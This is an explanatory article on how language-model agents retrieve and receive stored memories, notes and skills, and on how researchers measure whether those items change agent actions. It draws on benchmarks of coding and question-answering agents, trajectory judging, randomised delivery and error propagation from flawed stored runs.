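# Whether retrieved memories and skills change what language-model agents do

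## How memories and skills reach an agent

A language-model agent is a software system in which a large language model works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a search, a file edit or a click. A surrounding program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Many agents also have a memory store, which is text kept outside the model between tasks. The store may hold records of earlier tasks, facts about a user or written instructions for a kind of work. Delivery means placing an item from the store in the text the model reads at a given step. Developers build stores so that an agent can benefit from problems it has already solved, but whether it benefits depends on what the model does with the delivered text.

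### The loop and the context window

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". For example, when a coding agent has a bug to fix, the model receives the bug report and a list of tools, and outputs a command that searches the code for a function name. The host program, which researchers often call the harness, runs the search and adds the command and its result to the text. The model then reads the whole text again and outputs its next command. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer or the host program stops it. The full sequence of inputs, actions and results on one task is the agent's trajectory.

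The text given to a model must fit in its context window. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, defines this window as the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that a model can use in one call, input and output together. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, so a long task can fill the window on its own. A bigger window only partly helps, because of what Anthropic's guide describes as "context rot", in which models recall the window's contents less accurately as the number of tokens grows. This is one reason to deliver a few stored items rather than all of them.

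Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and running the model does not change them. The context window does not carry over between tasks either. For example, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes each session as starting with a fresh context window. A lesson from one task can therefore reach the next only if someone puts it into the context window as text or trains it into the weights. The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) calls these methods contextual augmentation and parameter internalization.

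Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, another survey, write a single step of such an agent as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \mathcal{I}, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(\mathcal{M}, o_t)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, 𝓘 for the fixed system instruction, o_t for what the agent observes at step t, and 𝓜 for the whole memory store. The model assigns probabilities to possible actions, and a_t is a draw from them. The store 𝓜 does not appear in the first expression. Only m_t does, the part that retrieval picked out for this step, so a note that stays in the store has no bearing on the action. (The formula leaves out the earlier steps of the task, which a real coding agent also has in its window.)

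### What a store can hold

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides stored experience into raw and condensed. Raw experience is a detailed trace of what an agent saw and did on an earlier task, which the agent can consult or replay. Condensed experience is a short lesson or rule that a model distilled from such traces, including traces of failed attempts.

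Other items come from past trajectories only indirectly, or not at all. User facts describe the person the agent works for. Claude Code, for example, keeps notes on a user's role, expertise and working preferences. A skill is a package of instructions for a class of tasks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) define it in *SkillsBench* as a folder with a required instruction file, SKILL.md, and optional scripts, templates or worked examples. They collected 2,014,000 community skills, counted source by source, before building their benchmark. A context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, holds standing instructions that the host program loads at the start of every session.

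The examples below all belong to one imaginary project, the code of an online shop.

| Kind of item | One-line example |
|---|---|
| Raw experience | The complete log of a past bug fix, with every search, file, edit and test result |
| Condensed experience | "Convert a timestamp to local time before taking its date." |
| User fact | "The user maintains the billing code and prefers small commits." |
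| Skill | A folder with written steps for preparing a release and a script that checks them |
| Context file | An AGENTS.md with the line "Run the test suite before every commit." |

The same sentence can be stored in more than one of these places. A rule about time zones in AGENTS.md reaches the model in every session, even one about the shop's logo, whereas the same rule in a searchable store reaches it only when a search finds it. Anthropic's documentation advises developers to put facts that every session needs in the context file and procedures with several steps in a skill.

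### From a bug fix to a stored note

Suppose the shop is in New York and its daily sales page counted some late-night orders under the following day. The database stores timestamps in UTC, and the code took the calendar date before converting to New York time, so an order placed at 23:30 on 31 March appeared under 1 April. A coding agent found the fault, swapped the two steps and ran the tests, which passed.

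The next step depends on the memory system. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested one on web browsing and on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of software issues. In this system, a language model first judges from the trajectory whether the agent succeeded, without an answer key. A second prompt then asks the model to extract at most three notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a content field. Successful runs yield strategies and failed ones yield warnings. The system adds the notes to the store without merging or pruning, a deliberate choice to keep other influences out of the results. Lessons from misjudged runs are therefore stored too.

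Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, edit more heavily. Their system at IBM writes strategy tips from clean successes, recovery tips from errors the agent overcame, and optimization tips from runs that succeeded inefficiently. It strips names and account details from subtask descriptions, groups similar descriptions, and has a language model merge duplicate tips. When tips conflict, those from successful runs take precedence over those from failed runs.

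### Finding the note again

Some weeks later, the agent is asked to fix the shop's monthly revenue report, which counts a few orders from 31 March in April. The memory store now holds hundreds of notes, and the host program has to find the one about dates.

It does this by comparing vectors. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get lists that point in similar directions. The host program computes a vector for each item when it enters the store, and another for the current task. The usual score is cosine similarity, which *A-MEM* (2025), a memory system for language-model agents, gives in this form:

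$$s_{q,i} = \frac{e_q \cdot e_i}{|e_q|\,|e_i|}$$

The vector e_q represents the query and e_i represents stored item i. The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides by their magnitudes, so the score depends only on their directions. For example, if the query is (3, 4), a note at (4, 3) scores (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, and a note at (4, −3) scores 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

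Systems differ in what they embed. A-MEM compares the query with the notes themselves. Ouyang and colleagues compare the new task with old tasks and retrieve the notes from the closest one. In the running example, their system would match "monthly report counts orders in the wrong month" against "daily page counts orders under the wrong day", and the wording of the note would not affect the search.

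The host program then sorts the items by score and takes the best k. Ouyang and colleagues set k to 1 by default, which means one earlier task and up to three notes from it. Many systems also apply a relevance threshold, a minimum score for delivery. Fang and colleagues apply the threshold first, typically between 0.5 and 0.7, and then take the top 5 to 10 of what remains. If four notes score 0.74, 0.61, 0.52 and 0.33, a threshold of 0.5 removes the last, and a k of 1 then leaves only the first. If the best note scored 0.45, the same threshold would leave nothing to deliver, whereas a system that only ranks would still deliver that note. Raising the threshold keeps out more irrelevant notes but also excludes some useful ones.

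These methods all use similarity as a stand-in for usefulness, but the two can differ. *Jetriever* (2026) reports that plain text matching works remarkably well when a question names the people or events concerned, but can miss a memory that is relevant only because macarons contain almond flour, since the wording doesn't reveal that link. Jetriever instead uses a model to estimate whether each stored memory would contribute to a good answer. *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) combines a rule's similarity score with a running measure of how useful the rule has been. Fang and colleagues also tried having a language model read the task and choose which kinds of tip to look for, which required one more model call. *AI Meets Brain* reports that similarity search remains the dominant method but suits facts better than procedures, because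 two tasks can share vocabulary and still require different steps.

### The text the model sees

Once the host program has chosen an item, it pastes the item into the model's input. Ouyang and colleagues put the title and content of each note into the system prompt, the block of standing instructions that comes before the task, and leave out the description. Adapted to the running example, the model's input would contain something like this:

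> **Notes from earlier tasks.** These may help with the current task. Use a note if it is relevant. Before each action, state whether you will use the note.
>
> **Title:** Convert to local time before taking the date
>
> **Content:** The database stores timestamps in UTC. Late-evening orders were assigned to the wrong day because the code took the date before converting to local time. Add a test with an order at 23:30 local time.
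>
> **Current task.** The monthly revenue report counts some orders from 31 March in April. Find the cause and fix it.

The model receives the note as text, just like the task. Only the words that introduce the note mark it as something the model "remembers".

Designers place and introduce such text in different ways. Fang and colleagues insert tips as a section of guidelines between the task context and the agent's standard instructions, and give each tip a priority level and a trigger condition. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt. The Dual-Grained system can put a memory before the question to guide the agent's approach, or after it to help the agent check its answer. The example's instruction to use a note only if relevant follows the original prompt of Ouyang and colleagues, but not every system includes one. These details matter when comparing experiments,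 since two studies may deliver the same lesson with quite different instructions for using it.

### Who decides when the text arrives

In the running example, the host program ran the search and inserted the note before the model produced any text. A host program can also deliver memories at several points during a task. *Agent Memory Distillation* (2026) describes one that gives a small model memories from a larger one. At the start of a task, it provides a general plan and worked segments for up to six subtasks that the small model has listed. It provides examples of how to call a function only after a call has failed. Similarly, a developer using Claude Code can tie a rule to certain files, and Claude Code adds the rule to the context window when the agent opens one of them.

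An agent can also retrieve information itself during a task. Anthropic offers developers a memory tool that lets the model create, read and update files outside the context window. The company's engineering guide calls this style of retrieval "just in time". The agent keeps only light references, such as file names, in context and loads the contents when a step requires them. Searching during the task takes longer than reading something prepared in advance, and the agent may spend time on fruitless searches.

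Claude Code combines the two. At the start of a session, it loads the context file and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, of an index called MEMORY.md. Detailed notes are in separate files that the agent has to open itself. The time-zone note would probably not be among them, because Claude Code's automatic memory skips debugging fixes. Skills work similarly. A skill's full instructions load when the user invokes it or the model judges it relevant, though how well agents judge relevance is a separate empirical question.

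How a note reaches an agent affects what an experiment can show. When an agent repeats a mistake described in the note, the model failed to act on the note if the host program had put it in the context window, but the agent may not have read the note at all if it was supposed to open the file itself.

### The assumption behind delivery

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, put the relation between storage and use into a formula. In simplified notation, for one stored memory m and one particular query, it reads

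$$\text{effect}(m) = \Pr(\text{retrieval of } m) \times D(m)$$

The left side is how much having m in the store changes the expected outcome. D(m) is the difference m makes once it is in the text the model reads. The first factor can be very small. On two benchmarks of questions about long conversations, Behnam and Wang could not estimate the usefulness of many of the memories that the questions required (54% on LongMemEval and 67% on LoCoMo), because retrieval did not return them. Better embeddings, thresholds and schedules affect this first factor. The second factor, D(m), depends on the model that reads the text.

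Designers have often taken the second factor for granted. Inserting notes into the system instruction guarantees only that they are in the context window, but Ouyang and colleagues write that it ensures the agent's choice of action is grounded in useful past experience. In its documentation, Anthropic describes its own context files more cautiously, as "context, not enforced configuration", with no guarantee of strict compliance. Zhao and colleagues write that work on self-improving agents commonly assumes that agents use stored experience faithfully, and they test that assumption.

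For the shop's revenue report, an agent using the note as intended would open the function that assigns orders to months and check whether it takes the date before converting the time zone. If it does, the agent would swap the two steps. If the function already converts first, the note's advice is still sound, but the error is somewhere else and the agent should keep looking.

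## What it means for a memory to shape an action

A memory influences an agent only if the agent acts differently from how it would have acted in the same situation without it. Suppose the agent fixing the shop's revenue report receives the note about time zones and then swaps the two steps, as the note suggests. It might have made the same edit without the note, because it had already read the code and seen the problem. The record of that run shows only what the agent did with the note, not what it would have done without it.

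### Five facts about one note

A study may show that a note reached an agent without showing whether the agent needed it, used it or benefited from it. The table lists five separate facts and one way each can fail to hold in the shop example.

| Fact | Question | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Did the text reach the model's input? | Other notes score higher, and this one stays in the store. |
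| Relevance | Does the text apply to this task? | The note arrives while the agent is resizing the shop's logo. |
| Novelty | Does the text add to what the model can already see? | A comment in the code already gives the same advice. |
| Action | Did the agent use the text in something it did? | The agent reads the note and keeps searching the payment code. |
| Effect | Did that action help or harm? | The agent rewrites a correct function and breaks the daily sales page. |

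In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) require more for relevance than a topic, file or function shared with the task. A note from another situation must supply a cause or procedure that applies to the current one. They judge accuracy separately, because a false note can address the right problem and a true one can mislead an agent.

Because of these distinctions, an agent that ignores a note is not always at fault. It is right to ignore an irrelevant note, and it may lose nothing by ignoring a relevant one if it had already learned the same thing from the code.

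### When the action matches the note

Suppose the agent searches its store in the middle of the task and reads the note at step 6. At step 7 it converts to local time before taking the date, without mentioning the note. Whether this edit counts as acting on the note depends on the earlier steps. If the agent wrote at step 4 that it planned to convert first, that plan explains the edit. If it only asked at step 4 whether time zones might matter, either that question or the note could have led to the edit, and the record doesn't show which. If it only printed the function at step 4, and neither the task nor the code mentioned the conversion, the idea first appears in the note, so the edit counts as acting on it. Xu and colleagues give their model judge an example with this structure, about adding a delay between retries of a failed request.

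*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) has a similar rule for classifying what agents do after opening records of past runs. Even when an agent's actions match the record, the agent counts as having confirmed its plan only if it explicitly says that the record agrees with that plan.

Even when an idea first appears in a note, a capable agent might have worked it out unaided one step later. One remedy is to test agents with facts they could not work out. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) built tasks that depend on details from earlier sessions, such as an agreed refund amount, and checked automatically that the value appeared nowhere in the later task's inputs or initial data. Without memory, agents scored 0.00 on these tasks, so a correct amount in a refund command is good evidence that memory supplied it. In one test, the text delivered to gpt-4.1-mini contained the latest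 value of a changed fact in 55 episodes, and the model acted on that value in 30 of them. A human annotator agreed with the automatic tracing of memory use on 93 of 100 sampled episodes. In the other seven, the program had missed a use, typically because the agent had reformatted the value.

Researchers can trace a refund amount or an address from a memory to an action by looking for the same value in both. A lesson such as "convert before taking the date" supplies no specific value to look for, so they have to use other methods. They can compare success with and without memory, change the memory text given to the agent and rerun the task, or judge the lesson's influence from the recorded trajectory.

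### Success with and without memory

The most common evidence is a comparison of the same agent's success rates on the same tasks with memory on and off. Since nothing else differs, a large enough gap shows that memory changed the outcome.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) tests whether lessons from earlier work help agents with 111 coding tasks from 90 repositories, and it draws on 3,634 trajectories of that work. It includes a task only if a lesson from an earlier task had raised deepseek-v4-flash's success rate, so useful experience existed for every task, at least for that model. When five other models were given the same lessons, success rose by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points on four of them and stayed at 67.1% on deepseek-v4-pro. The 95% confidence interval for the change included zero for all five models.

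In a second test, four memory systems (Mem0, SimpleMem, MemoryOS and A-MEM) built their own records from the same history and delivered the top-ranked one before the task began. Each system was tested with three models. Eleven of the twelve pairings scored 0.2 to 5.5 points below the no-memory baseline, while MemoryOS with glm-5 scored 2.0 points above it. Only the interval for Mem0 with glm-5 excluded zero (−10.59 to −0.45). The results give little evidence that these systems help on such tasks, but they don't show that all eleven lower-scoring pairings did harm.

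Part of the explanation is that many success counts could not rise. Each model attempted each task four times per condition, and in 42.0% of the combinations of task, model and memory system, it had already succeeded all four times without memory, so a delivered record could lower the count but not raise it. *VibeMemBench* also reports 64 cases in which the same record raised the count for one of two models, deepseek-v4-pro and kimi-k2.7-code, and lowered it for the other. In 61 of them, the model that gained was the one with the lower count without memory. *VibeMemBench* concludes that a record's value depends on how well the model does without it. That is plausible, but chance alone would produce some of the same pattern, because an unluckily low count in four runs tends to rise on a repeat and a luckily high one tends to fall.

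Gains and losses from memory can also cancel out, so an unchanged success rate does not show that memory had no effect. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solve earlier tasks from a repository in order while a memory system built a store. They then froze the store and ran the agent three times on a later task. They report gains over the no-memory baseline as Rescue and losses as Harm. For the memory system MemOS with a long repository history, Rescue and Harm were both 9.9% on 133 tasks that the agent had mostly failed without memory. The success rate was 35.3%, the same as the baseline's.

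Other systems did better on these tasks, with success rates of up to 42.6%. On 50 tasks that the agent could usually solve already, the five systems averaged 3.2% Rescue and 3.7% Harm when the history mixed related and unrelated tasks. When the history contained only related tasks, Rescue was almost the same and Harm was 2.5%.

Some of this movement is noise, since an agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next with no change in memory. When Xu and colleagues compared pairs of no-memory runs over 500 tasks, each run solved an average of 18.1 tasks that the other failed. The differences were about as large when they compared runs with memory to runs without it. The runs with memory solved 17.3 to 20.4 tasks that the no-memory runs failed, and failed 15.3 to 21.4 that the no-memory runs solved.

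Null results need similar care. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) tested memory on eight pairs of question-answering datasets and found no effect on accuracy distinguishable from zero. It claims only to rule out effects larger than about 4.6 percentage points. The runs without memory also had extra failures, but the paper could not attribute these to the lack of memory because the order of the runs might have caused them.

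Leaked answers can also distort the comparison. Without any memory, Chen and colleagues' agent solved 93.31% of 344 tasks when it had unrestricted web access, and it often found the original fixes online. It solved 73.16% when those sources were blocked.

### Changing what the model reads

Turning memory on gives the model both a lesson and more text to read. *VibeMemBench* separates the effect of the lesson from that of the added text by testing models with a fixed passage of everyday sentences unrelated to software. With this passage, success was 0.7 to 3.4 points below the no-memory baseline on the three models tested, so extra text alone did not reproduce the gains from the verified lessons.

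A shorter run is weak evidence that an agent used the content of a memory. The verified lessons cut glm-5's average run from 77.1 steps to 66.2, but the everyday sentences also cut it, to 69.3. For deepseek-v4-pro, the irrelevant passage saved slightly more steps than the lessons did (3.2 versus 2.7).

Deleting part of a record can test why it does harm. Many of the failing records contained stretches of raw transcript, including instructions meant for an earlier task. Most of the damage seems to have come from the volume of text rather than from the model obeying those instructions. The benchmark's designers deleted the lines flagged as instructions from 62 such records and reran the tasks, which recovered 0.60 successful runs per record, out of four. Deleting the same number of other lines at random recovered 0.48. In one case, a 334-line record from A-MEM sent deepseek-v4-pro to the wrong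 file on a task whose verified lesson was five lines long. The model had solved that task four times out of four without memory, but never solved it with the record.

The designers also replaced failing records with the verified lessons. Across 160 cases in which a program had attributed the failure to the record's form, this recovered 196 runs. It is hard to attribute that gain to form alone, because the replacement lessons differed in content as well as length. The program's labels are also uncertain. When two other language models labeled the same failures, they agreed that the supplied record caused most of them, but often disagreed about whether the system had retrieved the wrong history or presented the right history badly.

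*ConMem* (2026) makes a simpler comparison. The same model answers a question once with a particular memory and once without it, and a judge compares the two answers without knowing which is which. Because answers vary from one generation to the next, *ConMem* also judges separately whether the model substantively used the memory. If it did not, the memory's effect counts as neutral, even if one answer was better. Zhao and colleagues take a related approach, testing faithful use by altering stored experience.

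Such experiments fit the definition of influence most closely because they compare an agent with itself. However, each change requires new runs, and long agent tasks are expensive to repeat. Two runs may also diverge early for reasons unrelated to memory, so that their later actions respond to different situations.

### Judging the recorded trajectory

*Delivered, Not Used* examines what the agent did with each delivered item in existing trajectories. Its method, MemUse, first reconstructs the exact text the model received, because a search may deliver only a preview of a note. It then assembles the prior context, which is everything the model could see at that call except the delivered text. The prior context makes it possible to tell whether the note added anything.

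Each item also has a credit window, which opens when the model first reads the item and normally closes when a later delivery of the same item replaces it or the task ends. Repeating an item unchanged while the model can still see it does not count as a new delivery. Only actions inside the window can count as uses of the item, but their consequences may appear later. If the agent edits the revenue report inside the window and runs the tests after it closes, the test result still shows whether the edit helped.

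A language model with tools for searching and reading the trajectory then judges five signals for each item:

- *Relevance*: whether the text applies to the task or to what the agent is trying to do at that moment.
- *Accuracy*: whether evidence confirms the item's claim, contradicts it or does neither.
- *Novelty*: whether the content is new, settles a question the agent had raised, or repeats something established.
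- *Influence*: whether the agent acted on the item, used it to open a fuller version, merely mentioned it, or did none of these. The judge can also leave this undetermined.
- *Observed effect*: for items the agent acted on, whether the action improved matters, made no difference, did harm, or had a consequence that the record does not settle.

A retrieved item usually counts as acted on only if the agent uses a specific detail from it that appears nowhere in the earlier context or steps. General advice to run the tests doesn't qualify, since agents do that anyway. An item also counts if the agent explicitly says it is following it.

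A program checks that the judge has read the evidence its verdict requires. For example, the judge must read every step in an item's credit window before it can declare the item unused. In 627 cases, the judge tried to declare an item unused, or used in only a minor way, before it had read every step, and the program sent it back to read the rest.

### What 8,000 runs contained

Xu and colleagues applied this to all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agent, mini-SWE-agent running gpt-6-luna, worked through the tasks in a fixed order with each of three memory systems, one of them in two configurations. With MemGovern, the agent can choose to search a fixed collection of cards written from past GitHub issues and fixes. Mem0 extracts notes from the agent's earlier conversations and places matching ones in the system message. TencentDB Agent Memory inserts a block of working principles, an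 index and a catalogue of skills into every model call. Four runs of each configuration gave 8,000 episodes, and four runs without memory gave another 2,000.

| | MemGovern | Mem0, local and global | Mem0, local | TencentDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success against no memory (points) | +0.40 | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Relevant share of a delivery, on average | 15.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 28.5% |
| Relevant items left unused | 51.3% | 79.7% | 77.1% | 75.1% |
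| Items acted on | 112 | 121 | 160 | 321 |
| … helped | 84 | 86 | 108 | 143 |
| … harmed | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| … made no difference | 3 | 8 | 9 | 44 |
| … undetermined | 15 | 25 | 41 | 132 |

The systems' success rates are indistinguishable. All are within 0.4 percentage points of the no-memory baseline of 72.95%, whose own four runs ranged from 71.8% to 75.0%. Irrelevant memories may explain this, since on average 71.5 to 98.6% of the items in a delivery were irrelevant in the judged trajectories. TencentDB's relevance was comparatively high largely because of its block of general principles, which the judge always considered relevant but the agent acted on in only 9 of 1,996 episodes.

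The agent also made no visible use of 51.3 to 79.7% of the relevant items, meaning that it did not act on them, open a fuller version or mention them. Redundancy explains some of this, but 48 to 90% of these unused items, depending on the configuration, contained something new.

Items that the agent did act on usually helped. Of 714 such items, 421 helped, 16 harmed, 64 made no difference and 213 had an undetermined effect. These are small numbers beside the 172,194 items judged. Memory can also help without raising the success rate, because in 260 of the 383 episodes with helpful use, the agent solved the same task in all four runs without memory.

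Individual episodes also sometimes failed despite helpful use or succeeded despite harmful use. Of those 383 episodes with helpful use, 89 failed. In one, the agent followed a MemGovern card's advice to repair a subset check in a mathematics library, but not its advice to fix a related equality error. Of the 16 episodes with harmful use, 5 succeeded. In one, a skill written for a different bug sent the agent to the wrong component of a documentation tool. The agent reproduced the error, ruled that component out and fixed the right file two steps later.

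Whether an item is accurate is also separate from whether it helps. Ten items helped even though the evidence contradicted their claims, for instance because testing a mistaken fix revealed the real cause. The evidence contradicted only 3 of the 16 harmful items.

When the agent's result with memory differed from all four baseline runs, the difference usually had no recorded link to memory. In 71 episodes, the agent with memory solved a task that all four baseline runs had failed, but only 6 of these episodes contained helpful use of memory. Counting all 71 as successes of memory would therefore have been a serious mistake. In another 87 episodes, the agent failed a task that all four baseline runs had solved, and only one of these contained harmful use.

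### How far to trust the verdicts

These counts depend on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's judgments, and Xu and colleagues did not measure how often those judgments agree with people's. The program's checks establish that the judge read the relevant steps, but not that it interpreted them correctly. The judge also saw the reference fix for each task, though not whether the agent's run had passed. The instructions allow it to use the fix only to assess relevance and accuracy, but access to the fix may make it easier for the judge to identify a note as relevant than it was for the agent during the run.

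Another problem with MemGovern's figures is that some of its cards came from earlier attempts to solve the benchmark's own tasks. The researchers traced 7 of its 84 helpful uses to three such cards but did not measure the overlap across the whole collection. All the figures come from one agent model working on Python repositories.

The verdicts are also observational. "Acted on" means that the judge found a link in the record between an action and the item, but MemUse doesn't rerun the agent without the item to see what it would have done. "Unused" means that the judge found no such link, though the item may still have had effects that don't show in any single action. For example, MemUse's judge would presumably label the everyday sentences in *VibeMemBench* irrelevant and unused, yet glm-5's runs were shorter on average when they were present.

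Chen and colleagues read trajectories differently and found more harm than Xu and colleagues, who found only 11 failed episodes with harmful use of memory out of 8,000. Chen and colleagues took 76 tasks that their agent had solved in all three runs without memory, and manually inspected its failures on those tasks with memory. They attributed a failure to memory only when memory had visibly shaped the failing decision or edit, and found 115 such cases. They ran each task with five systems, three kinds of history and three repeats, for a total of 3,420 runs, so this happened in about one run in thirty.

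The two studies used different models, agents and memory systems, so their rates are not directly comparable. One likely reason for the gap is that Chen and colleagues built their histories around related tasks, which gives an agent more plausible material to misuse. In the most common failure, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component or stage, often after finding the right file. In other cases, it adopted assumptions that were no longer true, changed more than the task required, or kept using a remembered approach even after there was evidence against it.

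### Randomising delivery

Neither a success rate nor a judged trajectory shows how much one particular note raises or lowers success in ordinary use. Comparing logged tasks where the system delivered the note with tasks where it did not can mislead, because the two groups may differ in difficulty. The system delivers the time-zone note when a task resembles a date problem. If date problems are hard, the note can appear to lower success even if it helps with every one of them.

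Behnam and Wang remove this bias by leaving part of the choice to chance. In their Causal Memory Policy, the usual search fills most of the places in the context window, and a few places go to items drawn at random from a chosen pool. With T tasks, k random places per task and a pool of P items, each item appears about Tk/P times. For 90 tasks, two places and 32 items, that is 5.6, and the method balances the draw so that every item appears exactly five or six times. The probability of receiving a given item is then known in advance and has nothing to do with the task. The estimated value of item m is a difference between two averages:

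$$\hat{D}(m) = \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{t:\,m\ \text{shown}} Y_t \;-\; \frac{1}{T-n_m}\sum_{t:\,m\ \text{not shown}} Y_t$$

Here Y_t is the score on task t and n_m is the number of tasks for which m was randomly placed in the context. Suppose the time-zone note appears in 6 of 90 tasks, and the agent solves 4 of those 6 and 42 of the other 84. The estimated effect is 0.67 − 0.50 = 0.17. Its standard error is about 0.20, so the result is compatible with the note being useless or even harmful. Randomisation removes the bias, but a precise estimate would require the note to appear in many more tasks.

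Randomly deleting notes from the store would be less informative than randomising delivery. On LongMemEval, 52.2% of such changes to the store did not affect what the search returned. Behnam and Wang measured how well each design's estimates separated memories that a question required from those it did not. Deleting from the store gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.54, and randomising delivery gave 0.66. AUC is the probability that a required memory receives a higher estimate than one that is not required, so 0.5 is equal to guessing.

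An item's value also depends on the question. Estimating it separately for each question raised the AUC on LoCoMo from 0.58 to 0.78, but no way of averaging those estimates predicted the item's value on new questions well. The experiments also relied on a pool that included the memories known to be relevant. Pools chosen by three practical rules without that knowledge contained almost none of them.

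Behnam and Wang tested the method on question answering with gemini-3.7-flash, and the only outcome they measured was the answer's score. For an agent, Y_t could instead record whether its next action was to open the function that converts dates. The difference between the averages would then measure the note's influence on that action, whether or not the agent later fixed the report.

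## How closely agents repeat the cases they retrieve

Language-model agents often repeat what they did on a retrieved past task, particularly when that task closely resembles the current one. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, call this the experience-following property. They define it as a tendency for an agent's output to be highly similar to a retrieved record's output when the two inputs are highly similar. An agent can follow a faulty record as closely as a correct one, so the property does not imply that the agent succeeds.

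### Measuring the two similarities

Xiong and colleagues studied three agents that use raw experience. Each record pairs an old task with the agent's output, and the host program gives the agent the best-matching records as worked examples. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

| | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Write code that answers questions about hospital records | Plan a car's path over the next few seconds | Name the type of attack in network traffic |
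| Test tasks | 2,392 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Records delivered per task | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Input similarity | Cosine similarity between embeddings of the two questions | A score that falls as the two driving situations, written as vectors, move apart | Average relative difference between the traffic features |
| Output similarity | Score from a code plagiarism detector | A score that falls as the two paths move apart | Similarity between embeddings of the two answers |

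For AgentDriver, the output similarity of two paths v₁ and v₂ is

$$\exp(-\gamma\,\|v_1 - v_2\|^2), \qquad \gamma = 1$$

Identical paths score 1, paths at a distance of 1 score 0.37, and paths at a distance of 2 score 0.02. The paper is inconsistent about which paths it compares. In the main text, output similarity means resemblance to the retrieved record, but the appendix describes the AgentDriver score as a comparison between the predicted path and the correct one, which would measure accuracy.

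Xiong and colleagues tracked the running averages of input and output similarity as each agent worked through its tasks. When the system kept adding records, the store came to hold closer matches, and input and output similarity rose together. With a fixed store, both averages were low for AgentDriver. The other two agents showed similar patterns, as did AgentDriver when it ran on GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. The researchers call the correlation strong, but present it in plots and give no coefficient in the text.

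Running averages are weak evidence about individual tasks, because any two quantities that both rise as the store grows will correlate, even if a closer match on a particular task does not make the agent copy more closely.

### Whether the outputs would match without memory

Another, simpler explanation is that a model often produces similar outputs for similar tasks, so the agent might have done the same thing without any memory, as with the time-zone note in the shop example. As the store grows, most of its records come from the same agent, so new code may resemble old code only because the same model wrote both.

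The most direct control would be to run the agent without any retrieved records and compare its output with the record it would have received. Any similarity would then come from the task and the model. Xiong and colleagues compare four policies for adding records, but the agent receives records under all four, so the study lacks this baseline.

Two of their other experiments bear on the question because they change the stored outputs but not the stored tasks. In one, the researchers kept the same records but replaced the paths AgentDriver had produced with the correct ones, and the agent did better from the start. In the other, they added random noise to the paths in a fixed store, and AgentDriver's success rate dropped rapidly within 500 tasks. If the agent's output depended only on the current task, neither change should have affected its performance.

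These experiments show that stored outputs influence the agent, but not how much of the measured similarity comes from copying, because the researchers report success rates for them rather than output similarity. Researchers test this influence more directly when they plant wrong advice in a store.

### How a flawed run spreads

Suppose the shop's agent had instead repaired the daily sales page by subtracting five hours from every timestamp. That is correct in winter, but in summer New York is only four hours behind UTC, so an order placed at 00:30 in July would appear under the previous day. The tests pass because they use January dates, and the system stores the run. When the monthly report needs fixing, the system retrieves this run as the closest match, and the agent subtracts five hours there too. The system then stores the second run, so it has two faulty records it could retrieve for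 the next date problem.

Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. To test it, they started each agent with the same store of records and tried four policies for adding to it. They then combined some of these with policies for deleting records. The table gives success rates in percent, with the final number of records in brackets.

| Policy | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
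| Add nothing | 16.9 (100) | 40.5 (180) | 60.3 (100) |
| Add every run | 13.0 (2,411) | 32.5 (2,125) | 60.0 (1,300) |
| Add runs that a language model approves | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
| Add runs that pass a check against the answer key | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |
| … and delete rarely retrieved records | 39.0 (302) | 50.9 (467) | 61.8 (148) |
| … and delete records with poor results | 42.7 (784) | 51.8 (846) | 67.7 (755) |
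| … and apply both deletion rules | 42.9 (248) | 49.8 (323) | 63.5 (82) |

Two of the agents did worse when they added every run than when they added none, and the third did about the same. One possible reason is that the agents copied their own mistakes. Consistent with this, when AgentDriver stored every run, or every run that a model approved, its success rate fell further behind that of the version with error-free records as it completed more tasks. When it stored only runs close enough to the correct path, the gap narrowed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks it did slightly better than with the error-free records.

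Filtering runs with the answer key simulates having a person check every run, which few deployments could do. Filtering by a language model's approval is more realistic, but results varied by agent. It nearly doubled EHRAgent's success rate relative to the fixed store, even though approval meant only that the agent had signaled it was finished. AgentDriver did worse with model-approved runs than with its fixed store.

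### Deleting what does not help

The first deletion rule removes records that the system has not retrieved recently. For EHRAgent, this means any record not retrieved during a period of 200 tasks. When the answer key determined which records were added, this rule shrank the three stores by 60 to 83% and lowered the success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points, so most of the stored records contributed little.

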